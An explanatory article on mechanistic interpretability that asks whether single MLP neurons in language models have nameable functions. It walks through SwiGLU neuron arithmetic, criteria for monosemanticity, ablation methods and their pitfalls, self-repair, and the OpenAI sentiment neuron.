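# Do individual neurons in language models carry interpretable semantic functions?

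## What is a neuron in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a passage of text continues by scoring every possible next word or word fragment. Much of its arithmetic happens in small repeated units called neurons. Each neuron produces one number, called its activation, which varies with the text. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model that Meta released in 2024, has 458,752 neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Researchers disagree about whether an individual neuron has a function that a person could name, such as making a particular word more likely or responding to French.

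The answer matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. If individual neurons have interpretable functions, researchers can partly explain how a model reached its output by looking at which neurons were active. Otherwise, they must first re-express the model's activations in other units. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to represent activations using a large number of rarely active features. The SAE reproduces the original activations only approximately, so some of the model's behaviour depends on an error term that researchers can't interpret.

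For several years most of the field took the second route. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The obstacle was polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reopened the question with the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), which rejects that explanation. From preliminary audits of one model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job (strictly, 90% of neuron "poles", a term explained with the equations below). In November his colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026) reported experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* and made the same complaint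 about translation, that it delays ordinary science until someone has transformed the model. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, because neither "neuron" nor "one job" has a single agreed meaning.

### Where the neurons sit

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, put the bookkeeping in one line:

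stream after layer i = stream after layer i−1 + attention output + MLP output

No layer overwrites anything. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This produces a logit for each token, a raw score that a further step converts into the probability that the token comes next. Each logit is the dot product of the stream and that token's vector, so it is high when the two point the same way. If a layer adds a vector that points in the "Paris" direction, "Paris" becomes more likely unless a later layer cancels the change.

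The neurons are in the middle of the MLP block. The block expands the residual stream's vector into a longer list (from 4,096 numbers to 14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B) and applies a nonlinear function to each entry. It then uses a matrix called the down projection to compress the result to the original width. Each entry in the longer list is the activation of one neuron.

### The arithmetic of one neuron

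The plain version of a neuron has two fixed vectors, one for reading and one for writing. Let x be the residual stream at some token, after a rescaling step that precedes the MLP. Then:

activation = ReLU(in · x)

what the neuron adds to the stream = activation × out

The dot product *in* · x measures how strongly x points in the neuron's input direction. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a plain neuron is either off or on to some degree. The neuron's output vector, *out*, is its column of the down projection. This vector stays fixed after training, and the text changes only how much of it the neuron adds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts the model's output when the context activates it.

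Most current models use a more complicated neuron. Noam Shazeer proposed it under the name SwiGLU in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 all adopted it because it trains better, although the theoretical reasons, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), remain poorly understood. A SwiGLU neuron reads two directions, *gate* and *up*, and multiplies the results:

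activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU (also known as Swish) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps large negative inputs to nearly zero. A gated neuron differs from a plain one because it multiplies this result by a second factor, up · x, which has no such function applied to it and can be positive or negative. For example, if the gate reading is 3 and the up reading is −2, the activation is SiLU(3) × −2 ≈ 2.86 × −2 ≈ −5.7. The neuron then adds −5.7 times its output vector, *out*. If *out* points towards "Paris", this makes "Paris" less likely.

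| gate · x | up · x | activation | effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | +5.7 | adds *out* strongly |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | subtracts *out* strongly |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | subtracts *out* weakly |
| −1 | −2 | +0.54 | adds *out* weakly |

Researchers call each sign of a neuron's activation a pole. The two poles of one neuron write opposite vectors, usually on different texts, so they can have different functions. This is why Cammarata counts poles instead of whole neurons. Which pole is positive is an accident of training. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that flipping the signs of both *up* and *out* leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. A claim such as "this neuron's positive activations mean X" therefore holds only for a particular set of weights.

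*Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (Linghao Kong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a negative gate, as in the two bottom rows of the table, can still carry useful signal, even though SiLU never falls below about −0.28. The paper studies neurons whose input distributions are far from a bell curve. It finds that the slightly negative region, where smooth functions still let some signal through, helps models tell syntactic patterns apart.

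In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens and kept the neuron's 16 strongest examples for each of the four sign combinations. They knew from the weights that the neuron's output vector points towards "again" and that both of its reading vectors point away from it. Because the two reading vectors are so alike, they expected the two readings to share a sign most of the time, but in 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the up reading negative. The next word in those cases was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead", which has no obvious link to "again", though the negative activation does make "again" less likely where another adverb belongs. They found no pattern when the up reading was positive, whichever sign the gate had. The neuron was easy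 to interpret only when both readings were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. It then fired on words like "once", where "again" was a likely continuation, and added to the "again" direction. A tool that kept only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed this pattern, because a nearly closed gate keeps such activations small.

That neuron reads one direction and writes roughly its opposite, which is common near the end of a model. Gerstner and Schütze's earlier paper compared the up vector with the output vector of every neuron in 12 models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In all 12, the median was positive in the early layers, where neurons tend to add more of what they detect, and negative in the last ones, where they tend to remove it. The measure takes little compute because it needs only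 the weights, but as the "again" neuron shows, a neuron may not fire on real text the way its weights suggest.

### Why single coordinates are special

People expected individual neurons to mean something because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately. This distinguishes the 14,336 axes, one per neuron, from the infinitely many other directions in the vector space.

If two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating the axes changes what the layer computes, so the original axes are a real feature of the network rather than an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Arora and colleagues, following earlier work at Anthropic, call such a set of axes a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes features more likely to line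 up with it.

Unlike the activations, the MLP's output has coordinates that there is no special reason to expect to be individually meaningful. The down projection mixes all the activations into a vector of the residual stream's width. Apart from some details of rescaling, one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing what the model computes.

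Arora and colleagues measured how much this distinction matters in Llama 3.1 8B, using subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They looked for small sets of units that could preserve the model's choice while every other unit of the same kind was held at its average value. The sets built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from coordinates of the MLP output. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains this gap. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features had treated the MLP output coordinates as the neurons, which put neurons at a disadvantage.

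A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons during training but does not guarantee it, and the choice of nonlinear function seems to affect how much they align. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that replacing the usual function with one called SoLU raised from 35% to 60% the share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis about what the neuron represents. The raters worked blind, and the models performed about as well as before. But the gain shrank in the largest models, and the researchers also found evidence that SoLU hides some other features by making them smaller, so making more neurons interpretable does not necessarily make the whole network easier to interpret.

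### Other things that papers call neurons

Most work on individual units uses "neuron" for the MLP's hidden unit, as above, but some papers use it for any output of any weight matrix, including those in attention. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* that Qwen2.5-72B has "over 1.1 billion neurons". In the narrower sense, the model has about 2.4 million (80 layers of 29,568). Counting every output of every weight matrix gives only about 7 million, so the 1.1 billion figure probably counts each unit again at every token position.

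The wider usage affects both the headline number and what it means to remove a neuron. Qin and colleagues place most of their critical neurons in the down projection. Each output of the down projection is one coordinate of what the MLP adds to the residual stream, and it sums contributions from all the hidden units in that layer. Removing such an output is a different intervention from removing a hidden unit, so findings about one do not carry over to the other.

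Even the strict count leaves many neurons to interpret. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. They kept the most active neurons and set the rest to zero, allowing the prediction loss to rise by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. Even if each of those neurons had a perfectly clear job, a person would have to combine a great many of them to account for a single word.

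### What counts as an interpretable function

Two researchers who agree on the unit and look at the same neuron can still disagree about whether it has one function. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) finds five criteria in use for calling a unit monosemantic, the opposite of polysemantic, and argues that they are related but not equivalent.

The oldest method of interpreting a neuron is to collect the texts on which it fires and check whether they have something in common. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) gives a strict version of this criterion, in which only inputs that share a specific concept may activate the neuron. A second criterion, reliable detection, also takes into account texts that have the concept but don't activate the neuron. A neuron that fires only on French text, but on just a tenth of it, meets the first criterion but is a poor detector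 of French.

Then there is description: can someone say briefly what the neuron does, and is the statement accurate? *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) supplies a way to score this, devised for SAE features but just as usable on neurons. One model writes a description from some example texts. Another uses the description to predict the unit's activations on texts that played no part in writing it. The score is how much better those predictions are than uninformed ones:

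lift = average score with the description − average score of the baseline

A positive lift shows that the description carries some information, but the lift can be small, so a description's accuracy is a matter of degree.

The two remaining criteria concern the model's computation more than the texts. One is that the unit plays a single causal role, meaning that the rest of the model uses it for only one purpose. The other is that the unit is as small as it can usefully be, meaning that splitting it would not give a better explanation.

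A hypothetical neuron illustrates how a neuron can meet some of these criteria and fail others. It fires in wedding speeches and, in tennis commentary, after "thirty". In both places its output vector raises the logit of "love". The two kinds of text are unrelated, so the neuron fails the test of coherent inputs. It also fails as a detector of "love", because it doesn't fire before the word in restaurant reviews, where other neurons supply it. But the description "raises 'love' in tennis scores and wedding speeches" is short and predicts well enough when the neuron will fire. The neuron also has a single causal role, promoting one word. It could be split into a tennis part and a wedding part, which wouldn't help predict the next word but would help show whether the model separates the two senses of "love".

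*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model toward "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron does this with a negative activation, which subtracts its output vector. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates does not include "John".

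*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* holds that a unit has to meet only two conditions to be monosemantic. It must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and breaking it down further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria either give inconclusive evidence that a unit meets these conditions or describe whether it is easy to understand, which people also want. By this standard, the "love" neuron can qualify despite its mixed inputs. The causal condition is persuasive because an explanation of the model needs to capture a neuron's effect on the model. But the proposal settles less than it seems to, because somebody still has to choose the level of detail. Tigges and colleagues concede that a neuron's label can depend on what one counts as a single concept. Cammarata gives the same warning about the 90%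 estimate, which depends on how weak activations are treated and on whether, for example, closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing or two.

A unit might also have a single clear role that people have no word for. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about SAE features, which may be structurally well defined but draw distinctions that match no human category. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE, more stable units tended to be more monosemantic. The rank correlation was 0.71, which is strong but leaves many exceptions.

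Gerstner and Schütze observe in *GLUScope* that most studies of neurons look at what activates them, fewer at what they write, and very few at both. Many published labels therefore rest only on the texts that activate the neuron. If the invented neuron fired on every tennis score and nothing else, but its output vector barely moved any logit and no later layer used it, it would pass the tests for coherent inputs, detection and description, yet have almost no effect on the model's output. Finding this out requires changing the neuron's activation and checking whether the output changes.

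## How is a neuron tested by switching it off?

Researchers usually change a neuron's activation by ablation. They run the model twice on the same text, overwrite the activation in the second run, and compare the outputs. The method resembles lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a part of the brain does from what patients can no longer do after losing it. Models are easier to study this way than patients because the damage lasts for only one run and researchers can choose exactly where to cause it.

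### Running the experiment

An ablation experiment starts from a hypothesis specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, a hypothetical neuron might fire mostly on French text and have an output vector that points towards French words such as "maison". If the neuron promotes French words, switching it off should make "maison" less likely relative to "house" in a French sentence, but should not change the model's answers to sums written in English.

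Many studies use prompts in minimal pairs, which differ in one detail and call for different answers. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) pairs 86 + 15 with 86 + 16, and "the key" with "the keys", where the right verb changes from "is" to "are". Because the two prompts are otherwise nearly identical, a difference in the neuron's activation probably comes from the detail that changed.

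The researchers then run the model up to the neuron's layer, replace the neuron's activation with another number, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. The weights do not change.

Researchers choose a measure that suits the hypothesis. For a claim about particular words, the natural measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "maison" minus that of "house". The subtraction cancels any change that raises or lowers both logits equally. For a claim about a type of text, researchers can use the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Damage to any of the model's abilities can raise loss and perplexity, so a rise in either doesn't show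 which ability suffered.

Removing almost anything from a model does some harm, so the same procedure has to be run on control neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) tested 2,672 "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in another model, out of the 36,864 neurons in the small open model Pythia-160M. Setting them to zero raised perplexity sharply, and by more than zeroing 2,672 other neurons, drawn at five different times with the same number from each layer. Matching by layer matters because some layers are far more fragile than others. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, excluded the first layer's MLP at the subject from its analysis because ablating it was "globally destructive".

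### Choosing the replacement value

Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to 0. This assumes that zero means "no signal", which is reasonable for a plain ReLU neuron that is off most of the time. It is less reasonable for a neuron whose activation is rarely zero, because the later layers were trained on its usual output.

Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average over some collection of texts. This keeps the constant part of the neuron's contribution and removes only the variation. The method relies on the average being a neutral value, which it may not be if the activation is usually either far above or far below it.

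Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on a different text. The new value is one the neuron really produces, but it may conflict with what the other neurons are computing about the current text. The method also assumes that the other text lacks the property being studied.

Suppose the French neuron's activation averages 4 over mixed text and reaches 6 on a French sentence, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the logit of "maison".

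| replacement | new activation | change in the logit of "maison" |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | −1.2 |
| mean | 4 | −0.4 |
| resample, English donor | 2 | −0.8 |
| resample, another French donor | 6 | 0 |

These figures hold the model's final normalisation fixed, a complication explained below. A loss of 1.2 logits cuts the odds of "maison" against an unaffected competitor by a factor of 3.3, and a loss of 0.4 by a factor of 1.5. The neuron adds 1.2 logits in total on this sentence, which is 0.4 more than the 0.8 it adds on an average text. Both measurements are correct, but 0.4 is the better one if the claim is that the neuron responds to French in particular.

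The mean also depends on which texts are averaged. An average over French sentences alone would be close to 6, so replacing an activation of 6 with that average would change almost nothing, and the neuron would look useless. If all the prompts share the property being studied, the test can miss a neuron that detects it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these choices on one scale. For a matched pair of prompts, let a be the neuron's activation on the prompt under test, a′ its activation on the partner prompt, and m the midpoint between the two. Replacing a with a value v then amounts to a dose:

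λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives the neuron the activation it has on the other prompt. If the French neuron is at 6 on a French sentence and at 2 on the English translation, the midpoint is 4 and zero ablation is a dose of −2. This pushes the neuron well below its activation on either sentence. If the two activations are closer together, at 4.5 and 3.5, zero ablation is a dose of −8. So when an experimenter zeroes a neuron on a thousand prompts, the strength of the intervention varies from prompt to prompt.

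The choice of method matters more in some cases than in others. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, switched off a random half of the attention units in the language model Mistral 7B. (They call these units neurons, but the units are not MLP neurons.) The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 50% with mean ablation and 48% with zero ablation. Resampling from random or machine-generated text lowered it to between 18% and 27%. Setting each unit to its most common value lowered it the least, to 51%.

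By contrast, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found mean ablation significantly more damaging than zero ablation in an image network. For sets of MLP neurons in language models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the two gave nearly the same results. With one method of selecting the neurons, the paper's score for how much a task depends on the set was 0.49 under both ablations. With another selection method, it was 0.50 under zero ablation and 0.45 under mean ablation. No type of ablation is always the least damaging, so a result that appears under only one of them needs an explanation.

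### Damage that says nothing about the job

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt the model. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the text, which is the effect the experiment is meant to measure. Spoofing inserts false information. Later layers may then treat a French sentence as English, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and produce nonsense. Damage from spoofing reveals little about what the component normally does.

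Their remedy is to search for the least harmful constant. Optimal ablation holds the component at the value a* that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(output with the component held at a, original output)

Here L is a loss that measures how far apart two predictions are. The argument for this choice is that a constant carries no information about the current text, so every constant deletes the same amount of information. If some other constant does more damage than a*, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

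Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early open model. Each test sentence named two people and broke off as one handed something to the other, so that the correct next word was the recipient's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage measured by the standard methods was therefore an artefact of the replacement value. But the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which write far more to the residual stream than a neuron does, so the share of damage caused by the replacement value could be quite different for single neurons.

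Optimal ablation has drawbacks too. Researchers have to fit a* separately for each component, and even the best constant may slightly distort what later layers compute. It also has the same problem as the French-only average, because when all the prompts are French, the best constant is again close to 6.

### Direct and total effects

The logit changes in the table are direct effects. They include only what the neuron itself adds to the final logits, with every other component's output held at its original value. In a normal ablation, the later layers recompute their outputs, so the logit change measures the total effect. A neuron that acts mainly through later layers can have a small direct effect and a large total effect.

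Measuring even the direct effect requires a choice about how to treat normalisation. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size (LayerNorm or, in many newer models, RMSNorm). Removing a contribution usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits get larger. Suppose "maison" has a logit of 15, and zeroing the French neuron removes its contribution of 1.2 and scales up everything else by 2%, which would be a lot for one neuron. The logit then becomes 1.02 × (15 − 1.2) ≈ 14.08. It falls by 0.92 instead of 1.2, although no later neuron or attention head has changed its output.

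In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) found that the total effect of ablating an important layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though damage can spread, because later layers partly compensated. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated each attention layer and MLP layer in turn, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts, and recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after. Compensation was strongest when they ablated middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this recovery came from another attention layer, which contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally reduce the leading token's logit and now reduced it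 less.

Whole layers are blunt targets, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test with single attention heads and a million tokens of ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair was found in several model families, but it varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

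When a head was switched off, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of its direct effect, on average, on the tokens where the head mattered most. Neurons also compensated. In Llama-7B, the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons had typically counteracted the head while it was on, and did so less after it was switched off. The neurons involved varied between texts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens.

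### Is the model really repairing itself?

Much of what is called "self-repair" may be ordinary behaviour that ablation makes visible, rather than a reaction to damage. In a simple case from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a logit, and a later one that reads from it subtracts 0.7x. Removing the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, without any new mechanism switching on.

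Ahmad and colleagues tested this explanation with neurons. They asked four models whether simple factual statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 18 has an output vector that promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". Giving it the activation from the opposite statement reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 52.7%. A neuron that determined the answer alone would reduce the margin by 200%, not 100%, because the swap replaces evidence for one answer with evidence for the other and so would reverse the margin. If the effect is roughly linear, neutralising the neuron would remove about a quarter of the margin, which is still remarkable for one neuron among more than 450,000.

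They then varied the dose and watched 81 later units, including neurons, whose output vectors involve words for truth or falsity. For 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of these were "counterweights" that moved against the central neurons. Straight lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses held back from the fit, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. We would expect this pattern if the opposition is always present, but not if backups switch on after a failure. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. However, the experiment covers only one task at one token position, and the units were a selected group.

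Components often oppose each other in undamaged models too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution up or down, the next layer's opposition rose or fell almost linearly with it. Removing the contribution entirely could make the next layer write in the missing direction, which looks more like genuine compensation. However, the researchers warn that interventions this extreme put the model in states that never occur in normal use.

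### What a null result can mean

In an ablation test, the size of the compensation matters more than its source. If ablation changes nothing, the neuron may have no role in the task, or other components may be compensating for its loss.

Backups are hard to find by ablating one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by how much damage each caused when ablated alone. Eight heads that earlier work had identified as backups ranked near the bottom. The ranking separated them from other heads with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.94 when heads were ranked by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed. A neuron could in principle be hidden in the same way, and a researcher who suspects this can ablate the neuron together with its likely substitutes.

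Noise is also a problem. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored MLP neurons for their importance to reasoning on two separate halves of a set of texts. For single neurons, the rank agreement between the halves was 0.059, close to chance. It reached 0.781 only for groups of about 100 neurons. So a ranking of all neurons by importance can be almost meaningless even when each measurement is made carefully. A few neurons could still have large, repeatable effects, because a rank correlation over thousands of neurons mostly reflects the many whose effects are tiny.

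### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. A neuron is sufficient if it can sustain the behaviour when the rest of the model carries no relevant information. Arora and colleagues tested sufficiency in their agreement experiment by keeping a small set of neurons working and holding all the others at their averages.

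A neuron can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary if other neurons can take over its role. A neuron in an early layer can be necessary for French without being sufficient, simply because the model needs it to read any text. When a set of neurons passes a sufficiency test, the result applies to the whole set, not to each neuron in it. For example, Arora and colleagues looked up descriptions of the neurons in a 500-unit agreement circuit and found one that fires before forms of "be" in various languages. That label is plausible for the task, but the circuit's success doesn't show what the neuron contributes.

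Some neurons work against the behaviour. The Pythia-1B study found neurons that promote the correct verb and others that seem to oppose it. Ablating an opposing neuron should make agreement better, so researchers who look only for losses will miss it. (Pushing an activation above its natural range, the subject of a later section, tests yet another thing: what the neuron can do, whether or not it normally does it.)

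### Do selective neurons matter more?

A neuron that fires only on French seems the obvious one to remove if the aim is to damage French. Morcos and colleagues tested the broader assumption that selective units are important, using networks that classify images. They gave each unit a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. They then zeroed each unit and recorded the rise in test loss. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so the more selective units there tended to matter less. (In the photograph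 networks a unit was a whole feature map, a grid of values rather than one number.)

The study is good evidence against using selectivity as a general measure of importance. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a cat unit matters for classifying cats, because the loss was averaged over every class. In a network with a thousand classes, removing a unit that is essential to one of them barely changes that average. The index also assumes that activations are never negative. In a gated neuron, positive and negative values can cancel in the denominator, so researchers would have to compute the index separately for each sign.

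Later tests in language models have measured the more specific damage, with mixed results. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looked for neurons in GPT-2 that respond to one sense of an ambiguous word such as "match". Across 53 words, mean-ablating the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating the same number of neurons that did not distinguish the senses changed perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17, respectively. Selectivity therefore predicted which sentences ablation would harm, but the difference from control neurons was smaller in larger models. Measured by how far the model's predictions moved, ablating sense-selective neurons had three to five times the effect of ablating controls in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times the effect in models of 12 to 13 billion.

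*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) did the same for grammatical roles, such as who performed an action and when. Removing neurons selective for Time lowered the models' scores on Time by 2.4% to 4.9%. Removing those for Location or Manner had almost no effect. Removing those for Agent, the doer of the action, lowered the scores of the two smaller models and raised those of the two larger ones, in one case by 14.4%. These figures come from single runs, and the researchers fine-tuned each model after removing the neurons, so it may have relearned what it lost. The near-zero results for Location and Manner are therefore weak evidence about whether those neurons mattered in the original model.

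### Double dissociation

Suppose that removing a group of neurons, A, ruins a model's arithmetic but leaves its grammar intact. A may be specialised for arithmetic, or arithmetic may simply be easier to disrupt than grammar. If removing a second group, B, ruins grammar but leaves arithmetic intact, fragility cannot explain both results. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) gives the example of patients who can speak but not sing, and others with damage elsewhere who can sing but not speak.

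Han and colleagues came close to this pattern with 46 tasks in six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They first scored every neuron on each task by an approximation that avoids ablating neurons one at a time:

score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on its partner) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the answer's logit difference changes with the activation. For the invented French neuron, the score would be (6 − 2) × 0.2 = 0.8. The researchers replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with those from the partner prompts, and tested the model on all the other tasks.

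| neurons ablated | accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Overall, the loss was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains, and mean and zero ablation gave similar results. Without the language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned correctly, and without the physical-reasoning neurons, they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

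This is strong evidence that groups of neurons specialise, but it doesn't show what any single neuron does, because 0.1% of a model such as Qwen2.5-72B is about 2,400 neurons. A group can have a clear function even if each neuron in it makes only a small contribution that may be hard to interpret.

### What makes a test convincing

Researchers have to predict what ablating a neuron will do before they ablate it. With hundreds of thousands of neurons and a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, ablating some neuron will always change something striking, and it is easy to think of a function that fits the change afterward. Ahmad and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their units from the weights alone and fixing the list before they ran any dose. A good prediction specifies which words or texts should change and in which direction, and researchers should check it on prompts they did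 not use to find the neuron.

A random neuron is often a weak control because it is nearly inactive on the test text, so switching it off has little effect. A fairer control comes from the same layer, is about as active on the test prompts and has an output vector of similar length. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) takes its use of random controls from brain-lesion research, where scientists compare targeted damage with damage elsewhere. The work on ambiguous words made a stricter comparison with neurons that did not respond to the difference in sense, since these differed from the targets in the property being tested.

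Testing tasks that the ablation should leave unaffected is as important as testing the one it should impair. Removing very few neurons can stop a model from producing coherent text. Such a model would fail every test of French, so a drop in French alone cannot show whether the neurons had a specific role in French. The unaffected tasks should be about as difficult as the target task, and ideally another ablation should damage them while sparing the target task, which completes the double dissociation.

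Finally, the test needs more than one replacement value. If the invented neuron promotes "maison", then setting it to 4, 2 and 0 should lower its direct contribution by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 logits, and the total effect should grow in proportion unless later layers respond to the change. Measuring both effects shows how much the later layers compensate. If the model still writes good French at 4 and 2 but not at 0, the more likely cause is an activation that the later layers rarely or never received in training.

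## Which single neurons have a known job?

Researchers have worked out what a few neurons do and checked their answers by changing each neuron's activation. These cases show that a single neuron can have a clear job. They are weaker evidence about the hundreds of thousands of other neurons in a model, because researchers usually found the neurons they studied by searching for extreme cases.

### The sentiment neuron

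The most famous case is the "sentiment neuron", which predates today's language models and is a memory cell in a recurrent network rather than an MLP neuron. A recurrent network reads text in order and carries a running memory forward. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained one at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. Its memory consisted of 4,096 numbers, or cells, and the sentiment neuron is one of them.

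The researchers found the sentiment neuron by accident. They were using the network's memory cells as input to a simple classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative, and they trained the classifier with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful cells to zero. According to OpenAI's *unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier relied on surprisingly few cells, and the team found the neuron when they investigated why. A cut-off on that cell alone separated positive from negative IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 cells together. Radford and colleagues took this to mean that the cell held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

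They also held the cell at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. The reviews were mostly positive at +1 and mostly negative at −1, although some of the negative ones contained cheerful sentences. The researchers suggest that this reflects the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

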